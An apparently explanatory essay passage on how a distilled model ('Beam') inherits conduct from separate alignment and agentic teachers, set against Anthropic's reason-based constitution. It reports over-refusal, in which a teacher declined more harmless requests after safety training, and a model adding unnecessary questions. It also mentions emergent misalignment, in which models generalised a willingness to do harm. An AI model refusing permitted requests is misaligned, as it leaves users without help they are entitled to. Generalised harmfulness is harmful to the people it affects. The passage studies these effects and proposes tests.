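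During reinforcement learning, the alignment teacher became 8.3 percent better, in relative terms, at refusing harmful requests, but it complied with 10.5 percent fewer harmless ones. Distillation reversed much of this, lowering refusals of harmful requests by 4.4 percent and raising compliance with harmless ones by 9.9 percent. In an earlier comparison, a teacher with 501 billion weights wrongly refused requests about half as often as one with 100 billion after the same training, although it did slightly worse on harmful requests. General capacity therefore seems to help a model tell harmful requests from ones that only look harmful. These figures measure how a model responds to requests, which is closer to measuring whether it acts well than whether it can explain what is right.

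Beam's training rests on the assumption that engineers can teach conduct and agentic skill separately and that one model will retain both. The student model learned programming only from the agentic teacher and safety only from the alignment teacher, so its good conduct has to carry over to writing code. The safety training included dangerous uses of tools, which helps somewhat.

Reflection AI worried that the student might become "split-brained" and behave like one teacher or the other depending on the style of the request. It hid hard reasoning problems inside friendly conversations and found no significant loss of reasoning ability. But the student sometimes failed to respond to small changes, such as a request for a different format, and needed stronger cues before it behaved like the alignment teacher. The hospital would care more about the opposite test, in which an ethical problem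 comes up during a long technical task.

The report also describes a milder case of conduct spreading. After the alignment teacher practised tasks that required asking a customer for missing details, it started asking unnecessary questions in ordinary conversation, and the engineers had to add penalties to stop it. This isn't misalignment, but it is another sign that habits of conduct spread beyond the domain where a model learns them.

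### Teaching the reasons

Anthropic's constitution, which describes how the company wants its Claude models to behave, explains the reasons for its guidance in the hope that they will generalise. This approach relies on transfer more openly than Beam's design does. A model that has learned only the rule "don't reveal a patient's condition to visitors" may refuse to tell the brother that confusion can be an emergency. If it has learned that the rule protects patients, it might see that general advice reveals nothing private and could save his mother.

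The two companies' methods overlap, though. To produce Beam's safety training data, Reflection AI gave a model the company's policy and had it reason about requests. Another model rewrote the reasoning as general deliberation, and Reflection AI left the policy out of the training data. So Beam also learns from reasons, at least for safety, and has to apply them without seeing the policy.

Emergent misalignment gives some support to Anthropic's hope, because it shows that models can learn something much broader than their training examples. But the models in those experiments generalised a willingness to do harm, and an ability to weigh unfamiliar reasons may not generalise as easily. A model might also learn to write excellent explanations without changing its decisions. To test this, researchers could train two copies of a model on the same decisions, including the reasons for only one copy.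 They could then put each copy in charge of a simulated front desk and compare whether it sends the ambulance.
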